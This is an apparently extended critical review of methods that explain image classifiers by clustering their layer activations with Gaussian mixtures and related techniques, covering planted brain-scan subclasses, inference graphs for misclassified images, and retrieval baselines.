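A researcher who finds clusters in the activations for "dog" usually has no subclass labels to check them against. The researcher can instead plant subclasses by building each class out of known groups, then train the network on the class labels alone and test whether an explanation method recovers the groups. Stano and colleagues did this with brain scans. Their method fits a separate mixture to each neuron's activations, so it doesn't need to estimate a covariance matrix. It explains a decision by showing training images whose activations fall under the same components as those of the new image.

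### From histograms to a binary code

The method starts from the activation matrix of one class. Stano and colleagues turn each neuron's column into a histogram and use EM to fit two Gaussians to it. They then discard flat components. Component $t$ counts as relevant only if its height at its own mean exceeds $q$ times the average height:

$$\mathcal{N}(\mu_t;\, \mu_t, \sigma_t^2) > q \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}(\mu_i;\, \mu_i, \sigma_i^2)$$

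The sum runs over all $N$ components of all neurons, and the user chooses the constant $q$.

A Gaussian's height at its mean is $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, so the rule sets an upper limit on width, equal to the harmonic mean of all the standard deviations divided by $q$. The rule does not depend on the component's weight, so a narrow component that covers three images can pass while a broad one that covers half the class fails. The harmonic mean is also very sensitive to small values. If 99 components have a standard deviation of 0.2 and one has 0.001, then with $q = 1$ the limit is 0.067, and the rule discards all 99 ordinary components. Stano and colleagues leave the choice of criterion to further research and mention variance and weight as alternatives.

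*ProtoSeam* (2026), a paper on training classifiers with mixture models, instead accepts a second component only if the smaller component has a weight of at least 0.15 and the two means are at least two pooled standard deviations apart. This rule found a second component in 706 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes when applied to the distances of 150 training images from their class mean. It would miss a group as small as the swimming dogs, which make up 4% of their class. It can also accept a second component in a class that has only a compact core and scattered outliers, because distance from the mean contains no information about direction.

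The next step turns each activation $v$ into two bits, one per component. The bit for component $t$ is 1 if the component is relevant and

$$\mu_t - \sigma_t^2 \le v \le \mu_t + \sigma_t^2$$

and 0 otherwise. Joining the bits of all neurons gives the image's code. It takes two bits per neuron, where a stored activation usually takes 32.

Stano and colleagues encode every training image of the class in this way and call the collection an atlas. For a new image, the network first predicts a class. The method then encodes the image with that class's mixtures and returns, as the explanation, the $k$ atlas images whose codes differ from the new image's code in the fewest positions (the smallest Hamming distance).

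The distance can also weight each bit by the number of atlas images in which it is 1, which favours common patterns. If a neuron had one component for the swimming dogs and another of similar shape for the remaining 96% of the class, the swimming bit would have about a 24th of the other bit's weight.

In *Explainable 3D convolutional neural network using GMM encoding*, Stano, Benesova and Martak (2020) tested an earlier version of the method on 3D MNIST, a set of handwritten digits turned into small volumes. They judged the most and least similar images by eye and measured how much memory the atlas needed, so the first retrieval scores came from the brain scans.

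### Encoding the worked neuron

The neuron in the earlier worked example has a narrow component (mean 0.2, standard deviation 0.1, weight 0.6) and a wide one (mean 1.0, standard deviation 0.3, weight 0.4). If every neuron were like this one, both components would count as relevant for any $q$ below 0.5.

The printed formula and the caption of the figure that illustrates it extend the interval around each mean by the variance either way, where one would expect the standard deviation. For this neuron, using the variance shrinks the narrow component's interval from 0.1–0.3 to 0.19–0.21 and the wide component's from 0.7–1.3 to 0.91–1.09. In the table, the left bit belongs to the narrow component.

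| Activation | Responsibility of the wide component | Code using standard deviation | Code using variance, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.005 | 10 | 00 |
| 0.20 | 0.006 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 00 | 00 |
| 0.75 | above 0.999 | 01 | 00 |
| 1.00 | above 0.999 | 01 | 01 |
| 3.00 | above 0.999 | 00 | 00 |

An interval of one standard deviation on either side of the mean contains 68% of a Gaussian. The interval printed in the paper contains about 8% of the narrow component and 24% of the wide one. As a result, about 86% of this neuron's activations get the code 00, compared with 31% under the one-standard-deviation interval.

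This makes the Hamming distance a weaker measure of similarity. Under the usual rule, two activations from the same component differ in about 0.44 bits on average, and two from different components differ in 1.36. Under the printed rule, two activations from the wide component differ in 0.36 bits, and two from different components differ in 0.32. On this neuron, two images that share the wide component would therefore look less alike than two images from different components.

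The damage partly cancels over many neurons, because a subclass may fall under the wide component in one neuron and the narrow component in another. For a balanced pair of such neurons, images of the same subclass differ in 0.51 bits on average, and images of different subclasses differ in 0.63. If the rule used standard deviations, these averages would be 0.88 and 2.72. The printed rule can therefore still retrieve the right images, but it needs many more informative neurons.

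The rule also depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying this neuron's activations by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten would leave the network's output unchanged, but the printed intervals would then contain 68% of the narrow component and 99.7% of the wide one. The effect may have been mild in the experiment, because its convolutional layers use batch normalisation, which tends to keep values on a scale near one. For example, the interval for a component with a standard deviation of 0.8 would contain 58% of its activations. It may also be that the software used standard deviations and only the printed formula is wrong.

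The code has another weakness that correcting the interval would not fix. Activations of 0.5 and 3.0 both become 00, and matching zeros count as agreement, so two images that are unusual in opposite ways can look similar. The mixture's density would distinguish these activations because it is far lower at 3.0, but the code discards it.

### Textures planted in brain scans

Stano and colleagues explain that a medical expert would have to label natural subclasses in brain scans, so they built artificial ones from TADPOLE, a collection of scans for Alzheimer's research. They used only scans of cognitively normal people, and only one per person, so that repeated scans would not form a natural subclass. Each of the two classes contained 361 images.

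They aligned the scans with a standard map of brain regions and filled chosen regions with a three-dimensional pattern. In the dataset with two subclasses per class, class 0 had either a chessboard in the superior frontal region or spheres in the superior temporal region. Class 1 had either spheres in the supplementary motor area or a chessboard in the precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain. The dataset with four subclasses per class used eight regions and added two kinds of stripes. (The paper's listings give the supplementary motor area and the precuneus different map numbers in the two datasets, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to find out which regions were meant.)

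The scans contain no difference between healthy and diseased brains, so only the textures determine the class. Because each pattern occurs in both classes, a network has to use location as well as pattern to classify an image. Within a class, each pattern always occurs in the same region, so the subclass of every image is unambiguous.

However, a network can solve the task without distinguishing the planted subclasses. For example, it could learn to detect the textures of class 0 and assign everything else to class 1. It would then classify perfectly without any neurons that respond to the textures of class 1.

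The classifier had six convolutional layers with eight channels each, followed by a layer of 128 neurons and the output layer. It used leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero, so the histograms have no spike at zero to distort the mixture. The classifier's test accuracy was 99.31% on both datasets.

### What the retrieval scores mean

Let $s_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th retrieved image has the same planted subclass as the test image, and 0 if it does not. The score for one test image is

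$$P_{acc} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{s_i}{2^i}$$

The nearest image counts for a half, the next for a quarter, and so on. If five images are retrieved and only the first, third and fourth match, the score is $0.5 + 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.6875$.

The maximum score is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \dots + \frac{1}{2^k} = 1 - 2^{-k}$, reached when every retrieved image matches. If each image matches with probability $p$, the expected score is $p(1 - 2^{-k})$. Picking images at random from the right class gives $p = \frac{1}{2}$ for two equal subclasses and $p = \frac{1}{4}$ for four. The paper does not give $k$, but one of its averages is 0.942, which is above the maximum of 0.9375 for $k = 4$. So $k$ was at least 5 and the maximum score at least 0.969. Random picks would then score about 0.48 to 0.50 on average with two subclasses and 0.24 to 0.25 with four.

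| Convolutional layer | Two subclasses, class 0 | Two subclasses, class 1 | Four subclasses, class 0 | Four subclasses, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.942 ± 0.310 | 0.887 ± 0.218 | 0.482 ± 0.159 | 0.415 ± 0.293 |
| 4 | 0.915 ± 0.305 | 0.882 ± 0.172 | 0.649 ± 0.182 | 0.560 ± 0.293 |
| 6 | 0.936 ± 0.308 | 0.872 ± 0.203 | 0.715 ± 0.147 | 0.694 ± 0.256 |

All twelve averages are well above chance. In the deepest layer, retrieval scores are 87% and 74% of the way from chance to perfect with two subclasses, and about 60% with four. Retrieval gets harder with more subclasses, but the drop is smaller after adjusting for chance than it is in the raw scores.

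The spreads for class 0 with two subclasses cannot be standard deviations of the score. A quantity between 0 and 1 with mean $m$ has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$. For the three means in that column, the limits are 0.233, 0.279 and 0.245, but the paper reports spreads of 0.310, 0.305 and 0.308. They can't be standard errors either, since with 73 test images those would be at most 0.033. They could be half the range of the scores, twice their standard deviation, or the result of a mistake in the calculation. The reported spreads can't be used to compare layers until someone clarifies what the plus-or-minus denotes.

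With four subclasses, the average rises between layers 2 and 6 by 0.23 in class 0 and 0.28 in class 1. Even with the largest possible spread, the standard error of each difference would be about 0.08 if the two layers' errors are independent, so the improvement with depth is probably real for this network. With two subclasses, both classes score slightly lower in layer 6 than in layer 2. Only one of the two datasets therefore supports Stano and colleagues' conclusion that deeper layers give better retrieval.

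In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) found a similar pattern with depth in a much larger experiment. They trained image classifiers on broad classes, each made of several ImageNet classes, and tried to recover the original classes by clustering the activations. Recovery generally improved with depth, though unevenly. It peaked at the end of the network in ResNet-50 and at the first of three fully connected layers in VGG-16. Stano and colleagues tested only convolutional layers, so their scores do not cover the layer of 128 neurons just before the output.

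### The check with layer-wise relevance propagation

To investigate the weaker results with four subclasses, Stano and colleagues ran LRP on one training image from each subclass. They also projected each class's codes onto two dimensions and looked for clusters by eye. They claim that a subclass forms a clear cluster when its texture has high relevance and a blurred one when the relevance lies elsewhere.

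With two subclasses, the relevance fell on the texture for both subclasses of class 0 and for the chessboard in the precuneus. For the spheres in the supplementary motor area, it fell mostly on natural edges in the scan. With four subclasses, the relevance matched the texture in only three of the eight images. This is roughly consistent with the network detecting some textures and classifying the remaining images by default. Class 1 also has the lower retrieval score at every layer in both datasets, possibly because the network relied more on the textures of class 0. The data are too few to confirm this.

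The claimed association is weaker than it sounds. In the dataset with four subclasses, the three highly relevant textures were in the superior frontal region, the superior temporal region and the supplementary motor area. Yet Stano and colleagues describe the clusters there as mostly overlapping, with only the superior frontal subclass as an exception. The other two textures therefore seem to be relevant without having clear clusters.

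The size of the textured region is a simpler explanation for the one clear cluster. Every neuron counts equally in the Hamming distance, and a larger region covers more neurons in a convolutional layer. The superior frontal region is several times as large as the hippocampus, which contained another of the textures in that class. A cluster could then stand out because its texture changes many bits, whether or not the network uses them. One could test this by planting the same texture in regions of different sizes, or by comparing relevance and cluster separation over all the images instead of eight.

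Stano and colleagues also assume that clustering the LRP heat maps would produce groups very similar to those from their codes, and conclude that their method is equally able to detect a model's different strategies. They did not test this assumption, and one heat map per subclass was too few to cluster. Their results with two subclasses give a reason to doubt it. The codes of class 1 formed visible clusters, even though the relevance for the one sampled supplementary motor image lay mostly outside its texture. If that image was typical, the codes reflected a difference that had little effect on the output, and heat maps would not have grouped the images the same way.

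### Is poor retrieval the network's fault or the method's?

Stano and colleagues attribute poor retrieval in some cases to the network having learned similar activation patterns for different subclasses, not to a shortcoming of their method. They suggest that a developer could treat this overlap as a sign that the model generalises too broadly.

This explanation is plausible for some subclasses, because the task does not require the network to separate them, but it would excuse any low score. The scores by layer also count against it. With four subclasses, retrieval for class 0 scores 0.715 from layer 6 but only 0.482 from layer 2. Each layer in this network receives only the output of the previous one, so any information about the subclass in layer 6 must also be present in layer 2. The low score in layer 2 therefore can't be due to missing information. Either natural variation between brains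 dominates the distances there, or the code has lost part of the signal.

Training a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the subclass labels from a layer's activations would help to separate these possibilities. If the probe identifies the subclasses accurately and retrieval does not, the activations contain the information but the distance does not capture it. Nguyen and Kornblith compared probe accuracy with clustering scores for every layer they clustered. Probe accuracy rose almost steadily with depth, whereas the clustering scores varied much more between neighbouring layers. Poor clustering is therefore weak evidence that a network has merged two subclasses.

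### The missing baselines

The experiment has no baseline, so it cannot show that the mixtures contributed anything. The most obvious baseline would retrieve the nearest neighbours by distance between the raw activation vectors, using the same network and layer but no histograms, Gaussians or bits. If it scored higher, the code would be losing information, and its only advantage would be using less memory.

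Comparing the raw scans is just as important, because retrieval might work well without a neural network. All the scans are aligned and each texture always fills the same region, so two images with the same texture might be close voxel by voxel (a voxel is a three-dimensional pixel).

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) tested both baselines with a similar design in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*. They randomly merged the classes of a dataset into two new ones, trained a network on the new classes, and looked up the most similar training image for each of 500 correctly classified test images. A retrieval succeeded if the two images came from the same original class. They repeated this ten times. The table shows average success rates using cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.

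| Compared quantity | Handwritten digits (MNIST), small CNN | CIFAR-10 photographs, small CNN | CIFAR-10 photographs, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| All hidden layers | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Each merged class contains five original classes, so a random pick from the correct merged class would succeed 20% of the time. On the digits, raw pixels did better than the last hidden layer, so a high success rate there is weak evidence about the network. On the photographs, the activations of all layers together did clearly better than pixels, but the last hidden layer alone did hardly any better. For textures in fixed positions, the comparison with pixels would probably be more like that for the digits than that for the photographs.

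These success rates count only the nearest image, so they are not directly comparable with the scores for the brain scans. A score of 0.715 could mean that the nearest image is correct in anywhere from 43% to 100% of cases. Hanawa and colleagues also tried a stricter test in which all ten nearest images had to match. With all hidden layers, the rate was still 0.89 on the digits, but it fell to 0.02 on the photographs with the small network and 0.16 with MobileNetV2. An explanation that shows several images together will therefore often include at least one from the wrong subclass.

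As a control, they also compared the trained network's similarity rankings with those from a network with random weights. On the digits, the correlation was 0.78 when the rankings used all hidden layers and 0.24 when they used only the last. Most of the all-layer ranking therefore came from the images and the architecture, not from what the network had learned. The same could be true of the 0.94 that Stano and colleagues obtained from the second convolutional layer alone. Running their method on an untrained copy of the classifier would show whether it is.

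K-means is another natural baseline. With two centres per neuron, it would replace the intervals with a single threshold and give every activation exactly one of two codes. An activation of 3.0 would then belong to the upper group instead of to neither. One could also run k-means on whole activation vectors and retrieve images from the same cluster. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) used k-means in this way on the features just before the final output, with two to five clusters per class. On a set of chest X-rays, it found clusters with a high proportion of chest drains, which are tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. This subclass is medically important because a classifier that relies on the drain detects patients who are already receiving treatment.

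Another alternative is to fit a mixture to whole feature vectors. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) models each subclass as a Gaussian in the network's feature space, clusters the feature vectors, and uses the clusters to retrain the network so that its worst-performing group improves. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) fits a mixture to the classifier's predictions together with image features from a separate pretrained model. This can reveal groups on which the classifier performs badly, but the image features don't show how the classifier processed the images. Comparing either approach with single-neuron codes on the planted textures would show how much the codes lose by ignoring how neurons vary together.

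### From planted to natural subclasses

Planted subclasses differ from each other far more than most natural ones do. Nguyen and Kornblith measured the effect of this difference using a dataset with 13 broad classes, each made of four related ImageNet classes. They also made a shuffled version, in which each broad class contained four unrelated ImageNet classes, and trained the same types of network on both. Clustering recovered the original ImageNet classes much better in the shuffled version. With related classes, the agreement between clusters and true labels was low, though above zero.

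These results suggest that a network can often recognise a natural class through features its members share. When the members have little in common, it may be easiest for the network to learn separate features for each group and combine them at the end. The brain-scan experiment resembles the shuffled dataset, because a chessboard in the frontal lobe and spheres in the temporal lobe have little in common. Its scores therefore probably overstate how well the method would separate, say, two patterns of brain atrophy in patients with the same diagnosis.

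Natural subclasses sometimes appear in activations. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) presents a tool that computes the correlations between a layer's responses to images of one class and rearranges them so that similar images lie together. The groups it displays include different types of mushroom within the class "mushroom". Such examples come from visual inspection and do not establish how common natural subclasses are.

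Even where clusters exist, they may change when the network is retrained. Nguyen and Kornblith trained networks several times from different random starting weights and compared the clusters. The runs recovered the true subclasses about equally well, but they grouped the images very differently in most layers. Clusters were much more consistent in the last few layers of networks trained on shuffled classes. Stano and colleagues report results for one classifier per dataset, and their planted subclasses make consistent clusters more likely. With natural subclasses, two separately trained, equally accurate copies of a diagnostic network might retrieve different patients as the closest matches for the same scan.

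## Case studies: tracing a decision through clusters in successive layers

Retrieving similar images at one layer shows how the network groups its inputs there. Researchers can also follow an image through successive layers and record its cluster in each, hoping to find where a wrong decision began. Konforti and colleagues draw the result as an "inference graph", whose nodes are mixture components and whose edges link components in successive layers. Their evidence consists mostly of worked examples, such as a car that one network classified as a truck and a pineapple that another classified as a swing.

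### The most probable path through a fully connected network

In a fully connected network, Konforti and colleagues treat each layer's whole activation vector as one point and give each layer its own mixture. They join the mixtures into a hidden Markov model, in which a sequence of unseen states produces a sequence of observations. The state $h^l$ is the component in layer $l$, and the observation is the activation vector $x^l$. The model gives a sequence of states and observations the probability

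$$P(h, x) = \prod_{l} P(h^l \mid h^{l-1})\; p(x^l \mid h^l)$$

The first factor comes from a table of transition probabilities between the components of neighbouring layers. The second is a product of rectified Gaussians, one per neuron. EM fits both, using running averages that it updates after each batch of images.

An image's inference path is the most probable sequence of components given all its activations. With 40 components in each of five hidden layers there are about 102 million sequences, but the Viterbi algorithm avoids scoring them all. It moves forward one layer at a time and, for each component $k$, keeps only the best path that ends there:

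$$V_l(k) = p(x^l \mid k)\, \max_{k'} \big[ V_{l-1}(k')\, P(k \mid k') \big]$$

This takes 1,600 products between each pair of layers.

The path does not have to pass through the best-fitting component in every layer. Suppose a layer's activations are three times as probable under a "car" component as under a "truck" component, but the previous component leads to "car" with probability 0.05 and to "truck" with probability 0.40. Multiplying the relative likelihoods (3 and 1) by these probabilities gives 0.15 for "car" and 0.40 for "truck", so the path goes through "truck" unless later layers outweigh this difference.

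With layers of 1,000 neurons, though, the transition probabilities probably have little influence on the paths. The covariance matrices are diagonal, so the likelihoods of the individual neurons' activations are multiplied together. If each activation were only 1% more likely under the "car" component, the whole layer would be about 21,000 times more likely under it. Transition probabilities rarely differ enough to outweigh that ratio, so choosing the best component in each layer separately would give nearly the same paths.

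### The car and the handwritten nine

Konforti and colleagues call each cluster on a path a "decision junction". They label each image in the cluster by the cluster it enters in the next layer, then project the activation vectors onto two dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate the labelled groups. In their CIFAR-10 example, a misclassified car reaches a cluster in the third layer from which images continue mainly to car and truck clusters. The car joins the truck group and stays there until the output. They attribute the error to the car's unusual rear, which looks like the front of a truck.

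A second case, from Konforti and colleagues' supplement, is a handwritten nine that a network trained on MNIST misclassified as a four. The digit passes through clusters typical of nines in the first two layers, then moves from the third layer to a "four" cluster in the fourth. The researchers attribute the error to the open loop at the top of the digit.

Both explanations are plausible, but the projections can make the groups at a junction look more separate than they are. An average cluster contains 1,250 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, each described by the activations of 1,000 neurons. Even if those images were split at random into two equal groups, discriminant analysis could find a direction along which the groups' means lay about four standard deviations apart. Projecting images that were not used to choose the direction would show whether the separation is real.

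The layer at which a path goes wrong may also reflect the network's general behaviour more than the individual image. Slides by Konforti and colleagues give the average share of a cluster's images that belong to its most common class. In the five hidden layers of the CIFAR-10 network, this share is 34%, 39%, 67%, 99% and 100%. By the fourth layer a cluster almost determines the class, so nearly any car misclassified as a truck must enter a truck cluster by then. The car's path goes wrong between the third and fourth layers, which is roughly where one would expect any error to appear.

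Fully connected networks usually misclassify many new photographs, so with shares near 100%, the figures probably describe training images that the network had memorised. In *SIGN*, an extended version of the method, Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues (2023) report that fully connected networks concentrate memorisation in a single middle layer. The sharp rise between the second and fourth layers may be the same effect.

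### Visual words in convolutional layers

A convolutional layer has too many positions for one hidden Markov model, because each position would need its own hidden state and each state would depend on many others. Konforti and colleagues instead fit one Gaussian mixture per layer to the channel columns. They call the mixture's components "visual words" and the set of words in a layer its dictionary. They assign each column the word with the highest responsibility for it, so an image becomes a grid of words in each layer. Fitting the mixtures does not change the network.

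The researchers then count how often words in neighbouring modelled layers occur together. For a position $p$ in the higher layer, the receptive field $R(p)$ is the set of lower-layer positions that feed into it. The count $N(k, k')$ is the number of times, over a set of validation images, that word $k$ occurs at some $p$ while word $k'$ occurs somewhere in $R(p)$. Dividing by the total for $k$ gives the transition probability:

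$$\hat{P}(k' \mid k) = \frac{N(k, k')}{\sum_j N(k, j)}$$

Suppose the word "wheel" occurs at 100 positions, each with a receptive field of nine positions in the lower layer. If 90 of those 900 positions contain the word "curved edge", the probability of "curved edge" given "wheel" is 0.10.

This estimate averages over the receptive field, since a separate table for every offset would need far too many parameters, and so it loses the spatial arrangement of the words. A "face" word would have the same transition probabilities whether its "eye" words lay above the mouth or below it. Konforti and colleagues add heat maps of the offsets to their graphs to show the arrangement, but they do not use these maps to select nodes.

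### Choosing the nodes

A full graph would have thousands of nodes, so the method has to pick the few lower words that best account for a higher one. Let the higher word be $s$ and let $t_q$ be the word at position $q$ of its receptive field. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(s \mid \{t_q\}) = \frac{P(\{t_q\} \mid s)\, P(s)}{P(\{t_q\})} \approx P(s) \prod_{q \in R(p)} \frac{P(t_q \mid s)}{P(t_q)}$$

The approximation treats positions as independent twice, once given $s$ and once overall. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and grouping positions that contain the same word gives

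$$\log P(s) + \sum_t Q_t \log \frac{P(t \mid s)}{P(t)}$$

where $Q_t$ is the number of times word $t$ occurs in the receptive field. Each term of the sum is the score of one lower word.

For example, take a word that occurs 30 times and has probability 0.10 given the higher word, against 0.02 overall. Its score is $30 \ln 5 \approx 48$. A second word occurs 60 times, with probability 0.30 given the higher word and 0.25 overall, and scores $60 \ln 1.2 \approx 11$. It occurs twice as often but is weaker evidence for the higher word, because it is almost as common overall. If the first word's probability given the higher word were 0.01, its score would be −21, because its presence would be evidence against the higher word.

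The algorithm works backwards from the output. An output node represents all images that the network assigned to one class, and the algorithm scores every word in the highest modelled layer against it. The top few words become nodes, three per layer in the published class graph. The algorithm then scores each word in the next layer down by adding up its scores over all the chosen nodes and all those images. Because the total has no interaction terms, taking the highest-scoring words gives the best set for each layer. It doesn't guarantee the best graph, because when a word narrowly misses selection at the top, the words below it are excluded too.

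In the published graphs, an arrow appears only where the log ratio is positive, and it is green where the log ratio exceeds 1. The first word in the example would get a green arrow (1.61) and the second an ordinary one (0.18).

### Pineapples, swings and tractors

In VGG-16, a widely used ImageNet classifier, the graph for the class "pineapple" has three words at the top. Konforti and colleagues describe them as a "grassy head", a "pineapple body" and a rough texture with a round lower edge. The grassy head leads down mostly to a vegetation word, and from there to green textures and diagonal lines. The body leads down to yellow and brown textures. This is a believable account of how a network could recognize a pineapple from simpler parts.

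VGG-16 classified one photograph of a pineapple as a swing. The top of the graph for that image has words for a vertical rope shape, sand and foliage. The rope word leads down to vertical stripes, then to an isolated vertical line, and then to bright and green vertical edges. ResNet50, another ImageNet classifier, classified the same photograph correctly. Part of its graph has two successive words located on the fruit.

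Each graph starts from the class that its network predicted, and the score favours words typical of that class. For a photograph with both ropes and fruit, a graph that starts from "swing" will tend to show the ropes, and one that starts from "pineapple" will tend to show the fruit, even if the two networks have identical clusters. The difference between the graphs is therefore not enough to conclude that ResNet50 detected the pineapple and VGG-16 missed it. Drawing both graphs for both networks would give a fairer comparison. If VGG-16's "pineapple" graph also contained strong words located on the fruit, its error would come from how it weighted the evidence rather than from a failure to detect the fruit.

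The supplement has a similar case in which VGG-16 misclassified a tractor as a snowplow. The words selected for this image combine pale blue, grey and white backgrounds with vegetation or horizontal edges. For a tractor image that the network classified correctly, the selected words include wheels, grass and road. Konforti and colleagues conclude that the network recognises snowplows primarily by background colours, but one misclassified tractor is weak evidence for a claim about a whole class. A graph of correctly classified snowplows would be more relevant, because it could show whether the blade or the vehicle's body also matters.

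The supplement's zebra graph shows that the method is also useful when there is no error to explain. Each selected word in the third layer responds to stripes in one orientation, such as vertical or leaning left. The words beneath it differ mainly in how closely spaced the lines are. The network's clusters thus appear to group stripes of various widths by direction, which a heat map over the zebra would not reveal.

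### Correlated positions and shared scenery

The independence assumption has a large effect on the scores. Neighbouring positions share much of their input, so 30 adjacent patches of one texture are not 30 separate pieces of evidence. In the worked example, the first word alone multiplies the probability of the higher word by $5^{30}$, or about $10^{21}$. If the higher word occurs at 1% of positions, the formula then gives it a "probability" of $10^{19}$. Words with negative scores may bring this down, but the formula doesn't keep it below one, so the scores can only serve as a ranking.

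The ranking is also biased towards large, uniform areas. Suppose a sky word covers 60 positions and is 1.5 times as common under the higher word as elsewhere, while a wheel word covers 6 positions and is 20 times as common. The sky scores 24 and the wheel 18. If the sky were counted as six independent patches and the wheel as one, they would score 2.4 and 3.0, and the wheel would rank first. Counting each position separately could partly explain why sand, foliage and pale backgrounds are so prominent in the two error cases.

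An edge shows that two words occur together, not that the network uses one to compute the other. Tractors often stand in fields, so a wheel word will often have grass in its receptive field. The graph can then link grass to wheel even if the network's weights from grass detectors to wheel detectors are zero. This problem becomes serious near the output, where receptive fields cover most or all of the photograph and anything in the scene can appear to support anything else. Changing the lower activations while the network runs would test an edge directly, but Konforti and colleagues did not do this.

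The choice of classes also affects the edges. Because of the memory limit that capped the size of the dictionaries, Konforti and colleagues built each ImageNet model for only one class and its "neighbours", the classes that the network wrongly assigned to validation images of that class. The overall frequency of a word is presumably calculated from the same small group. If a green texture covers 20% of positions in "pineapple" images, 15% in images of the neighbours and 4% across ImageNet, its log ratio is 0.29 with the neighbours as background and 1.61 with ImageNet. The graph can therefore omit a feature that pineapples share with the classes most like them, although it may be necessary for ruling out the other 900-odd classes.

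Finally, Konforti and colleagues state in a caption that they added the tags themselves to make the figure easier to explain. The figure shows each word as the six examples with the highest responsibility. Ten classes of 1,300 images with 196 positions each give about 2.5 million columns, or an average of 1,700 for each of 1,500 words, so six examples are about a third of one percent of a cluster. A "rope" word might also contain fence posts, table legs and tree trunks. Asking people who don't know the predicted class to name a random sample from each cluster would be a better check.

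### Fitting words to labels

Konforti and colleagues tried two ways of fitting the dictionaries. Generative fitting maximises the likelihood of the columns, as in an ordinary mixture. Discriminative fitting adds up each word's responsibilities over all positions to get a histogram for the image. It then feeds this histogram to a linear classifier and adjusts the Gaussians so that the classifier predicts the image's label.

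They compared the two fitting methods on ResNet20, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, by the linear classifier's error. Discriminative fitting did better, as expected, since it minimises that error. Larger dictionaries reduced the error in every layer except the last, where more than 50 words brought no improvement and the error approached the network's own 0.088. They then used discriminative fitting for all their convolutional graphs. Their published code, *GMM CNN*, offers both options.

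The low error shows that word counts retain most of the information about the class, even though they discard position. But the histogram classifier learns the true labels, so its error does not measure how well the words reproduce the network's decisions. Two classifiers that each misclassify 8.8% of images could disagree on as many as 17.6%. The relevant figure for an explanation is how often the histogram classifier agrees with the network, especially on the images the network gets wrong.

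Discriminative fitting also changes what a cluster means. It chooses Gaussians that help separate the labels, and these no longer have to lie where columns are dense. A responsibility is therefore no longer the probability that a component of a well-fitting density produced the activation. If sand helps to tell swings from pineapples, the dictionary will tend to acquire a sand word whenever the activations contain that information, whether or not the later layers use it. The sand word in the misclassified pineapple's graph may therefore be there because it helped the dictionary separate the labels. Repeating the case with a generative dictionary would show how much of the explanation depends on the labels.

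### Local columns and pure neurons

The convolutional clusters differ sharply from those in the fully connected network. In the first, third, fifth, seventh and eighth of the ResNet20 layers that Konforti and colleagues modelled, the most common class makes up on average 12%, 11%, 13%, 17% and 16% of a cluster. With ten equally common classes, the lowest possible value is 10%. They conclude that columns stay local and diverse even where their receptive fields cover the whole image, and that the network classifies by combining several different words from different places. The later SIGN paper reports the same local character in the top layers of convolutional networks.

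The contrast arises partly because the fully connected clusters group whole images, while the ResNet20 clusters group columns from single positions, many of which contain sky or grass that several classes share. ResNet20 averages its columns into one vector before the output, and clustering those averages would make a fairer comparison. The averages could form tight class clusters, as Papyan and colleagues' results on neural collapse suggest, even if the columns remained varied. The figures also stop at the eighth layer, omitting the ninth, where the error from the word histograms came closest to the network's own.

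*Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) presents CNNVis, a tool that clusters neurons instead of activation vectors. It describes each neuron by its average activation on each class, which gives ten numbers for CIFAR-10, and groups neurons with similar averages. An expert tried it on a network with an error of 11.32% and judged every cluster in the top convolutional layer to be "pure", meaning that the image patches that most strongly activate a cluster's neurons all come from one class.

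The two findings are compatible. A neuron may respond most strongly to cars even though most positions in a photograph of a car contain road, sky or trees. CNNVis uses only the strongest responses, whereas a mixture fitted to columns models every position.

CNNVis clusters neurons using their average activations for each class, so it can't reveal subclasses. A neuron that outputs 1 for every dog looks the same as one that outputs 2 for half of the dogs and 0 for the rest. Its edges reflect actual connections because they come from the network's weights, with positive and negative weights averaged separately. But those weights are the same for every image, so the graph describes the network as a whole rather than an individual decision. For example, a strong connection from a neuron that outputs 0 for a given photograph contributes nothing to that decision.

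### PathFinder

In *PathFinder*, İrsoy and Alpaydın (2022) use k-means instead of a probability model. They cluster each layer's activation vectors separately, record each input's sequence of clusters, and count how many training examples pass from each cluster to each cluster in the next layer. A Sankey diagram shows these counts as bands, with common routes drawn wider than exceptions. Unlike Konforti and colleagues, they treat a convolutional layer's output as one vector per image.

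İrsoy and Alpaydın trained a small network to 99.25% accuracy on MNIST and used 30 clusters in its second layer and 15 in its third. Four paths through these clusters account for 97.3% of the zeros. All four pass through the same third-layer cluster, and İrsoy and Alpaydın interpret the four second-layer clusters before it as writing styles, based on the average image in each. They also list rare transitions. For example, 0.14% of the examples classified as zero pass through a third-layer cluster that consists mostly of sixes. Such transitions identify oddly drawn digits without requiring anyone to label them as odd.

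The number of paths depends on the number of clusters the researchers chose. Thirty clusters for ten digits average three per digit, so they could be expected to find two or three main paths for most classes. The four paths for the digit zero have shares of 27%, 25%, 22% and 23%. Distinct handwriting styles could have these shares, but k-means would also produce roughly equal groups by dividing a continuous range of slants and widths. The average image of each group would look like a style in either case.

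Results on the other two datasets were less clear-cut. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels, and İrsoy and Alpaydın used 100 and 20 clusters for the two layers. Most faces labelled "hat" passed through one cluster in the later layer, which was fed by earlier clusters whose images did not all contain hats. The label "rosy cheeks" drew mainly on two later-layer clusters that seemed to differ in hair colour. These are impressions from random samples, though such samples are more representative than the most typical examples.

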